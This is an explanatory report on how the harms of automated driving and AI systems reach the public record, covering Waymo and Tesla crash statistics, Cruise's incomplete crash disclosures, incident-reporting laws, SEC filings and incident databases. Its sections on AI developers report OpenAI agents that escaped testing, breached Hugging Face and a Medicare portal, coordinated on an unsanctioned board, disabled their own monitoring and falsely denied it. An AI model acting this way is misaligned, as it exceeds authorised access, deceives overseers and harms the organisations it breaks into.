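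Teoh and colleagues at IIHS found that Waymo's taxis had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall, which agrees closely with Waymo's own result, but the human benchmarks differ greatly in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles there, while Waymo's hub uses 6.71. Correcting for under-reporting would raise the 1.27 only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, because IIHS used the whole urban area, whereas Waymo weights its benchmark towards the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most. This weighting makes sense because dense streets have more crashes for everyone, but the choice of area can change the benchmark more than the correction for under-reporting does.

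The injury figures also favour Waymo for a reason unrelated to how well its cars drive. Nobody was inside the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS comparison, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that its air-bag figure, which doesn't depend on passengers, shows a similar reduction. Insurance claims provide another check that doesn't rely on police records. A study covering 25 million miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Waymo worked on the study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so the study was not fully independent.

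Outsiders can check most of Waymo's crash data, because the hub lists the federal report number of every crash, but they have to trust Waymo for the mileage. They can't calculate a crash rate for most other companies, because only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). California's regulators have published some mileage for others. Using such data, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco was below the human benchmark and that Cruise's was well above it. A good result for Waymo is therefore weak evidence about other driverless fleets.

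### Tesla's miles between collisions

Tesla's figures for FSD measure the software and a supervising human together. Tesla counts a crash as an FSD crash if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact, and as a "major collision" if an air bag or another irreversible restraint deployed, according to Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet*. InsideEVs' *Tesla Vehicle Safety Report Q2 2021* shows that the company applied a similar five-second rule to Autopilot in 2021.

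The rule keeps Tesla from excluding crashes in which the system switched itself off just before impact. But if the driver takes control ten seconds before a crash, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving. This lowers FSD's crash rate and raises the manual-driving rate that Tesla compares it with. NHTSA's 30-second window would include the crash.

By February 2026, Tesla had recorded 830 major collisions over about 4.4 billion miles with FSD on, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. With that many collisions, random variation would change the rate by only about 7% in either direction. The serious doubts are about the definitions and what Tesla compares the rate with.

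Road mix has been a problem since Tesla's early reports. Suppose FSD and human drivers are equally safe on each type of road, with one major collision per five million highway miles and one per million miles on other roads. If 90% of FSD's miles but only 40% of human drivers' miles are on highways, FSD has a major collision every 3.6 million miles and human drivers have one every 1.5 million. FSD then looks more than twice as safe only because it drives more on highways.

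Tesla now publishes separate figures for highway and non-highway driving, which removes much of this problem. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, objects that the company defines highways loosely, using map data, lane counts and controlled access. The split also makes it easier to quote the wrong number. In late 2025, Villpress reported that FSD had one major collision every 2.9 million miles, while The Verge Today reported one every 5.1 million. The 2.9 million figure probably covers only non-highway driving, but a forecaster who saw only one article would not know the other figure existed.

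Tesla compares FSD both with manually driven Teslas and with a "U.S. average" that it calculates itself. To get the average, Tesla divides total U.S. vehicle miles by the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. It chose tow-away crashes because it considers them the closest match in severity to its major collisions. The match is poor because a human-driven car counts if the other car needed a tow, even if its own air bags never deployed.

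The effect may be large. The average that Villpress quoted, one crash per 505,000 miles, is about 2.0 crashes per million miles. Waymo's human-driver benchmark for crashes that deploy the driver's own air bags is 1.06 per million miles, even though it covers busy city streets. By that benchmark, a car with a major collision every 2.9 million miles would be about three times as safe as a human driver, rather than nearly six times. The comparison is rough because Tesla also counts crashes that trigger other restraints, such as seat-belt tensioners, and the two companies cover different places. Still, it supports Koopman's complaint that Tesla overstates the crash rate of comparable vehicles.

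Federal data don't divide tow-away crashes between highways and other roads the way Tesla does, so the company splits the average using the pattern among its own manually driven cars. It estimates the average for minor collisions in a similar way. These parts of the "U.S. average" are therefore partly Tesla data. Tesla acknowledges that assumptions like these could skew the result in either direction. It also names unreported crashes as a limitation but doesn't correct for them, which favours human drivers.

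Tesla's main reply is that comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas is more valid, because the cars and the data collection are the same. This is a fair point about the vehicles, but driving conditions may still differ, because drivers choose when to use FSD and may take over when conditions get difficult. More recently, Tesla's *Article 39* page, part of its case for exemptions from European rules, reports 99% fewer minor collisions during highway lane changes than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. That comparison is too narrow to support a claim about driving in general.

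Tesla doesn't publish injury rates because, according to All Global News' *Tesla Safety Report*, it collects data automatically from its cars and prefers objective measures such as air-bag deployment. This is understandable, since sensors can't diagnose injuries such as a broken hip, but a car can kill a pedestrian without deploying its air bags. Forecasters therefore can't rely on Tesla's figures to resolve questions about deaths or injuries.

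*A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) points out that police records don't show whether automation was on, so researchers have to rely on rates that manufacturers choose to publish. Noah Goodall, a civil engineer who has studied Autopilot's crash rates, told The Verge Today that Tesla's Full Self-Driving seems on the surface to perform fairly well, but he has "very little faith" in the numbers because of what he called Tesla's past deceptions. Outsiders can't check whether he is right without auditable mileage from Tesla.

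### The Cruise crash

Companies also control the first account of an individual crash. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran her over and stopped (Fortune, 2024). Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi started to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet and causing severe injuries.

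More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before a meeting with the San Francisco mayor's office the day after the crash, The Verge Today reports. On 3 October, Cruise played or tried to play a 45-second video of the whole event to city officials and regulators, including NHTSA. Connection problems probably kept viewers in three of the meetings from seeing it clearly and in full, and Cruise's staff never pointed out the dragging. In early messages to some regulators, the company said only that the car had stopped after hitting her, according to documents that Fortune describes.

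Cruise also gave reporters an incomplete account. According to IoT World Today's summary of the later review, Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting the false impression that their car, rather than the Nissan, had caused the crash. They left out what their car did next. Cruise did not update its press statement after learning about the dragging, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*.

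On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit. The department said Cruise had not disclosed the car's movement after the first impact and had shown only part of the video, according to Luu's condensed version of the review. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. In December, the state's utilities commission ordered the company to explain why its first report had omitted the dragging, InsideEVs reports.

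Cruise offered the commission a settlement on 5 January 2024. A week later, according to Cruise (2024), a judge ordered the company to attach a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel to its request for approval of the settlement. Cruise and General Motors had hired the firm, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors and examined more than 200,000 documents. Cruise published the review on 25 January. According to the company's announcement, the firm found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators in the briefings on 3 October.

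Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients include Cruise and General Motors, and the firm's report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. On the day the report came out, Cruise revealed that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating, according to Smart Cities Dive.

In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over crash reports that left out the dragging. That November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. The admission doesn't strictly contradict the law firm's January finding, which was about the spoken briefings rather than the written report. But a reader who knew only that finding would have had a much more favourable view of the company.

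The table shows how three invented questions would probably have resolved on the public record at each date.

| Public record on | Did the driverless car add to the woman's injuries? | Did Cruise fail to tell regulators about the dragging? | Did Cruise knowingly file a false report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2023 | NO | NO | NO |
| 24 October 2023 | YES | Ambiguous, because the DMV and Cruise disagreed | NO |
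| 25 January 2024 | YES | YES | NO |
| End of November 2024 | YES | YES | YES |

A forecaster who gave the first question a 70% chance would have a Brier score of 0.49 on the earliest record and 0.09 three weeks later. The third question took more than a year to be resolved correctly, and only because prosecutors could compel evidence. The public had no video of the dragging in early October, so an administrator who ruled NO then would not have made a mistake.

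### Company data as a resolution source

Company data are often the most complete record available, and usually the only one for driverless mileage. Their main weakness as a resolution source is that a company can change a definition, sometimes for good reasons, while a forecasting question is open.

Release notes from Waymo (2025) document several such changes. In October 2024, the company began weighting its human benchmark by location, which raised the benchmark for injury crashes by 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles. Suppose a driverless fleet had 0.8 injury crashes per million miles. Its reduction relative to the benchmark would rise from 73% to 79%, and a question asking whether it would reach 75% would resolve YES instead of NO without any change in how the cars drove.

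In the same release, Waymo widened its definition of an injury crash to include injuries of unknown severity, which added crashes to its own count. It counted one in which a riderless minibike slid into its car after the rider had fallen off and been hurt. It credited feedback from two outsiders with prompting some of that month's changes. So not all of Waymo's changes to its methods have helped it, although the new benchmark had a far bigger effect than the few added crashes.

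Waymo has also dropped comparisons. In June 2025 it took police-reported crashes off the main page because California's police under-report minor crashes, though it kept the results in a download. In September 2025 it announced that it would stop comparing all crashes with any damage or injury, because NHTSA's new thresholds had made a fair comparison impossible. Both decisions were reasonable, but a forecasting question that relied on the second comparison would have lost its source and might have been annulled.

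A forecaster can trace what Waymo changed, since the company keeps old versions of its data online and explains each revision. Its crash counts are a better basis for a forecasting question than its percentages, because anyone can compare the counts with federal reports, while the percentages also depend on the benchmark. Tesla's figures are harder to use because the company updates them quarterly as a rolling twelve-month total. Each release adds a new quarter and drops an old one, so the published rate can improve simply because a bad quarter has dropped out.

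A company that withholds facts can still be a usable source for narrow questions. Cruise reported the October collision to NHTSA and to California's regulators, so a count of its crashes involving pedestrians would have included this one from the start. But Cruise did not at first tell the public what the car did after it stopped, and answering a question about AI causing harm requires that kind of detail.

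## What AI developers report about their own incidents

Cruise had to report its crash to an agency that publishes data on every crash it learns of. No agency publishes equivalent data on incidents at companies that build general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Laws in Europe and the United States require these companies to report certain incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from the companies' own announcements or from evaluators to whom the companies have given access.

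### Who has to report what

By May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had passed laws specifically requiring companies to report AI incidents, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

| Rule | Applies from | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | In practice, probably 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law | No duty to publish reports |
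| EU AI Act, Article 55 | 2 August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | AI Office | Without undue delay | No duty to publish reports |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2028 |

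The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the obligations for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 for sensitive uses such as biometric identification, and in August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. An online copy of Article 73, EU AI Act's *Article 73*, still gives 2 August 2026 as the article's start date.

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk but leaves Article 73's own date unchanged. Companies will therefore probably have nothing to report under Article 73 until those rules apply. Even then, most systems already on the market will be covered only if their makers significantly change the design. A forecaster who expects many Article 73 reports in early 2027 is probably relying on the old timetable.

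The duty for general-purpose models took effect earlier. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates it to 2 August 2025, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the July amendments, confirms that it still applies. Mengesha and colleagues write that the Act's definition of a "serious incident" leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

Under Article 73, the company also makes the first decision about cause. It must report the incident as soon as it establishes a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The 15-day deadline runs from when the company learns of the incident, so it can't postpone the report indefinitely by investigating further. If someone has died, the company must report as soon as it suspects a causal link. It must also tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later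 inquiry into the cause.

The American laws cover far fewer events. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A business that merely uses such a model has no duty to report. New York amended its law in March 2026 to align it with California's, and it now defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

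- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour

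New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's 15-day period starts when the developer discovers the incident. Neither state therefore requires a developer to report an incident it never notices.

New York's law may not last in its present form. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and DWT thinks both states' laws could be prime targets.

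### Why a confidential report can't resolve a public question

Suppose a forecasting platform asks, "Will a frontier AI developer have a critical safety incident in 2027?" On 1 March 2027, a developer loses control of a model and someone is injured. The company files its report with California on 12 March, within the deadline. Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. Those four answers would be enough to resolve the question.

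However, the statute exempts the report from California's public records law, so the platform's administrator can't obtain it. The state may pass it to legislators, the governor or federal agencies, but CalMatters (2025) notes that even they may get a redacted version. Unless someone leaks the report or the company announces the incident, the administrator will find nothing on 31 December and rule NO, even though a state official will have had the correct answer on file for nine months.

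The yearly summary would help resolve only some questions. California's emergency office must combine the incidents it has reviewed, remove names, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If its 2028 summary mentions one incident, the question above could resolve YES, provided that the platform had waited for the summary. A question about a particular company could not, because the summary would not name the companies involved. A summary with no incidents would be hard to interpret, since developers might have had none, missed them or decided that they fell short of the definition.

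New York's reports are also exempt from its public records law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. In Europe, national authorities must pass serious incident reports on to the European Commission, but Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has to combine or publish them.

The July amendments created one new public source. The AI Office can now fine the providers of AI systems it supervises or make their commitments binding, and it must publish those decisions with the companies' names. A forecasting question could resolve based on such a decision, but the decision would be about whether a company broke the rules and would come only after an investigation.

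Confidentiality has some justification. A report may describe a security weakness before anyone has fixed it, and companies may be more candid with an official than with the public. But NHTSA publishes the month, place and severity of crashes while withholding details that companies say are secret. A similar public file for AI incidents would allow many more forecasting questions to resolve correctly.

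### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by operating computers themselves. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring worked.

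This is probably the best-documented loss of control over AI agents so far, but the state said the break-in fell short of the reporting threshold in SB 53, California's AI safety law (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). That is unsurprising, because a loss of control must cause "death or bodily injury" to meet the threshold (DWT, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), and a break-in to a website rarely does. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, believes Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed an earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it.

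A question about whether any developer would report a critical safety incident to California in 2026 could therefore have stayed at NO throughout the affair, even though one about whether AI agents would hack another company without permission would have resolved YES within weeks.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that by 25 August, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September. According to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, he then served OpenAI with a subpoena as the company disclosed more incidents.

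California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored obvious signs that its agents had escaped their test environment (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If that is true, OpenAI could have detected the problem before the break-in. The court has not ruled on the allegation. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one (presumably METR's) and notified the organisations affected.

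Outsiders could not have learned from news coverage why the agents acted as they did. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue that investigators need an agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools it used. They also want investigators to see the agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning that many agents produce as they work. Public incident databases usually lack these records because companies contribute voluntarily and the records can be sensitive.

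Even investigators with full access may be unable to determine an incident's cause. When an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT excessively flattering, OpenAI could say only that several changes in combination "may have played a part". Ezell and colleagues also cite evidence that penalising a model in training for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the behaviour. An investigator who relies on the chain of thought may then see no sign of the bad decision.

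### The Medicare data portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's November article *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

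| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | July 2026 | June 2026 |
| Detection | Disputed; California alleges that there were obvious signs in the weeks before | Between June and September 2026 |
| Official notice | None required under SB 53, according to the state | September 2026 |
| Publication | By August 2026 | By November 2026 |

The Australian government found out between 63 and 121 days after the breach, depending on the exact dates. These two dates alone aren't enough to determine whether OpenAI was slow to notice the breach or slow to report it. The difference matters to a forecaster because better monitoring would shorten the delay in noticing, while a legal deadline that starts at discovery would shorten only the delay in reporting.

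Suppose a platform had asked in May, "Will an AI agent breach a government computer system by 31 July 2026?" The breach happened at least a month before the deadline, but the government didn't know about it, so the administrator would almost certainly have ruled NO. If the platform had kept the event deadline but waited until the end of the year to resolve the question, the answer would have been YES.

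The incident also had a clear victim with an official spokesman. If an agent had breached a small company's system in the same way, there might have been no prime minister to comment and little press coverage. OpenAI might still have told the company, but a private disclosure would not have resolved any forecasts.

### OpenAI's list of cases

Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. A case from those months that was published on 16 October would have been 15 to 24 weeks old. OpenAI disclosed the cases in batches, so some came out sooner after they happened.

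A forecaster who counted public cases at the end of June would have seen few cases that spring, then a surge when counting again in October. Neither count would have been a good guide to when the incidents happened, as with Tesla's batches of late crash reports.

OpenAI has sometimes been quicker to report incidents. On 20 October, the company described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this could be a "benign" kind of over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. A forecasting question that required only misbehaviour could have resolved YES on this disclosure, but one that required intent to deceive would have had no clear answer.

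The list is almost certainly incomplete. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If those incidents include all 19 published cases, OpenAI had published less than a quarter of them. The comparison is rough because the two counts may use different definitions and cover different periods, and a single published case could include several losses of control.

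California also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". According to Smalley, the state says OpenAI answered subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will keep sharing information. If the case goes to trial, the evidence may reveal more about the unpublished incidents than OpenAI's own list does, but it would probably come too late to resolve forecasting questions about 2026.

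### What outside evaluators can publish

Evaluators who work inside a company can see evidence that it would not publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic says it has given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

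In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

Readers know from METR's disclosure that stronger evidence exists, but they have to trust METR's reading of it. They have some reason to, since METR publicly contradicted Anthropic by saying that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

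That assessment was about the pace of research, but a report on an incident could have similar redactions. If the evidence stays secret, a forecasting question about whether METR will reach a certain conclusion could still resolve, but one about what an agent did or how many people it affected might not.

In November, OpenAI described its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The organisations each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction if a forecasting question closes in the meantime.

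Developers have good reason to redact the description of an unfixed security hole, because publishing it could help attackers. Anthropic's worry about speeding up its rivals is partly a safety concern, because faster AI development could be dangerous. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. Neither security nor the worry about rivals would usually justify hiding when an incident happened, what kind of system was involved or whether anyone was hurt.

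New York's law takes a sensible approach to redactions in the safety documents that developers must publish. DWT explains that a developer may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. The developer must describe what it removed and why, where possible, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The administrator of a forecasting question would then at least know that a relevant fact was missing, and would have more reason to annul the question than to resolve it NO.

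### What companies tell investors

Financial filings might be a more reliable source, because a listed company can be liable for misleading investors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies to describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested how well these filings cover harms that AI has caused in *Whose Risks Count?*.

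Researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, which rely heavily on news reports, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved. They used language models to sort both the incidents and the companies' risk warnings into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. The labels agreed closely with a human coder's on a sample of 100 incidents. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare a company's filings from before and after the incident.

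| Did the company disclose that type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Two incidents involving Alphabet, Google's parent company, illustrate the difference. In November 2024, its Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet had warned of that type of harm in earlier filings and did so again afterwards. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in any filing before or after.

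Companies never disclosed the relevant risk for 33% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, compared with 98% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The researchers suggest that companies disclose harms that could cost them money. The public usually can't sue a company for leaving it less well informed, as a person can for a violation of privacy.

The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but the number of such incidents stayed at roughly 25 to 35 a quarter. Companies have mostly added warnings about more kinds of risk, which doesn't mean they have become more open about particular events.

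Companies reported in their filings only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. A forecaster estimating the chance that a company will acknowledge a given incident to investors should therefore start from about 2%. This rate is for incidents that had already reached a public database, and events unknown outside the company may be even less likely to appear in filings.

Tesla had warned investors about the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents, the highest share among the eight companies with the most disclosed incidents. But it redacted the narratives in nearly all its federal crash reports, and a general warning that driver assistance might be involved in accidents doesn't explain what happened in any particular crash.

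The study covers only companies registered with the SEC. This excluded OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The incidents come largely from the news, so the study can't measure how often companies disclose events that the press missed. A company that leaves out a risk hasn't necessarily broken the law, since it may reasonably have considered the risk too small to matter to investors.

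Matching by type of risk favors the companies, because a vague warning about AI errors can count as disclosure of a specific failure. Allmendinger and colleagues therefore treat their finding that half of the incidents were covered as an upper limit. Even under a much looser test, which counted a warning about any AI harm as a match, 26% of the incidents had no matching warning.

### The disclosure paradox

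Suppose one developer has 100 incidents in a year. It monitors its agents closely, finds 80 of the incidents and publishes 60. A second developer has 300 incidents, finds 60 and publishes six. The public record would show ten times as many incidents for the first developer, although it actually had a third as many. The developer that monitors most closely and publishes the most can therefore appear to be the most dangerous. Similarly, a carmaker with good telemetry can appear to have the most crashes.

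OpenAI may be partly in the first developer's position. It complained that California's lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI's own officials gave the figure of more than 80 losses of control, which they could not have done if the company had never counted them. Other developers may well conclude that counting incidents is a legal risk.

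But the paradox doesn't show that OpenAI is safer than it looks. The company may have had more incidents than its rivals, and California alleges that it deliberately left out safeguards while testing its models. It could also have published more than other developers while withholding most of what it knew. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents mixes how often people report them, how widely companies use the systems and how often the systems cause harm. We can learn little from OpenAI's nineteen published cases without knowing how many agents it ran and how carefully it checked them.

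The reporting laws don't fully correct the incentive to avoid looking for incidents. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to report, and up to $3 million for later ones. But the duty to report starts only once the developer knows of an incident or has good reason to believe one occurred. A company with weak monitoring will reach that point less often and so have fewer reports to file. Placing evaluators with similar access inside every major developer would make the companies easier to compare, since the same people could apply the same definition to each.

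OpenAI's request for a stronger law in California makes sense, whatever the company's other motives, because its openness would be less of a disadvantage if every developer had to report the same kinds of incident. A broader law would also increase the number of reported incidents across the industry, even if the agents behaved no worse.

The same could happen at OpenAI without any new law. The company says it has created a framework for identifying and disclosing more misaligned behaviour by its models. If the framework works, OpenAI's list will probably grow faster in 2027. A forecaster who predicts a shorter list because they expect agents to behave better could then be right about the agents and still lose points on the question.

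## Public databases of AI incidents

OpenAI's list covers only one company and contains only what it chose to publish. As WilliamGunn suggested on Manifold, forecasters who want a wider view can use public databases, which outsiders compile mostly from the news. The best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), which relies on public submissions, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs AIM using software that scans the news. The two databases define a single incident differently, so their counts of the same events can differ widely.

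### How an event becomes an entry

An event enters AIID when someone submits a source about it, usually a news article. Mengesha and colleagues report that AIID had received 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some also search for incidents, so AIID's coverage depends heavily on what this small group reads.

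An editor then decides whether the source describes a new incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, and actual harm or a near miss. Editors leave out an event if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. But AI doesn't have to be the main cause, and AIID records public allegations without ruling on them. An event can therefore qualify for AIID on much weaker evidence than the forecasting questions about AI disasters require.

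AIID keeps reports separate from incidents. If a newspaper covers a robotaxi blocking an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, editors attach both reports to one incident. They date the incident by when it happened, if they can establish that, so an incident submitted in 2026 can increase the total for 2023.

Editors may treat a coordinated campaign, such as a series of deepfake scams by the same people, as one incident. The October 2026 version of the guide clarifies that a single event within the campaign can also have its own entry if it is well documented and useful to find separately. Editors are supposed to record a study that reports a general pattern of harm as an "issue" rather than an incident, but they have recorded some sources of this kind as incidents.

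AIM collects and classifies incidents automatically, without an editor reading each submission. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same occurrence into "events". AIM takes the events tagged with AI-related concepts, about 1,000 a day. Language models label each event an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to harm) or unrelated. They then label the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label among them. Finally, a model compares the event with the ten most similar entries already in AIM to determine whether to merge it with any of them.

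AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become a separate event. Suppose a man dies in November 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot, and his family sues the developer in March 2025. AIID should have one incident, dated 2024, with the lawsuit attached, while AIM may have one incident in 2024 and another in 2025.

AIID held more than 750 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed it, about 1,000 when Tuovinen searched it in 2025 for *Death by AI*, and 1,460 by mid-2026. The archive nearly doubled in about two years, but contributors also add old incidents, so incidents didn't necessarily become twice as frequent.

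AIM is much larger, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards by mid-2026. Its growth is hard to predict even from the OECD's own documentation, which gives an average of around 10 new incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another, or about 3,700 and 11,000 a year. AIM also switched to language models in November 2024 and began relabelling its older entries, so a count for 2023 could change years later.

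### What gets through the funnel

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel with six filters. The last column of this table uses an invented case in which a chatbot gives a harmful reply to a user who is thinking about suicide.

| Filter | What has to happen | How the case could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm happens and someone can notice it | The user never mentions the conversation |
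| Attribution | Someone recognises the harm as an AI failure | Relatives know the user was in distress but not that a chatbot was involved |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | The user deletes the chat |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | The family wants privacy |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | No AIID contributor reads the local newspaper that covered it |
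| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | The editor finds no specific event or harm |

The losses compound across the six filters. If 80% of cases get through each filter, 26% reach the database, but if only half get through each one, fewer than 2% do. Two kinds of harm that happen equally often could therefore differ almost seventeenfold in the number of cases recorded.

Public databases are most likely to record AI harms that are sudden, dramatic and obviously connected to AI, with an identifiable English-speaking victim who has the resources to complain. One example is a chatbot reply that goes viral, especially if the company apologises in public. Harms that people have to prove in court, such as algorithmic bias, have a moderate chance of being recorded, as do terrorism cases that governments keep quiet for security reasons. Slow, widespread harms are rarely recorded, particularly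 where the victims are poor or remote and nobody regulates the system. The reports that developers must now file with governments will do little to change this, since officials mostly keep them confidential.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tested the databases on one kind of harm, in which a person in the United States seeks support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them. They searched both databases for cases from 2024 and 2025, then separately estimated the real number of such conversations.

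| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Instances of harm in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | At least 5,000 times as many |
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10 times as many |
| Individual cases in AIM after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3 times as many |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
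| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
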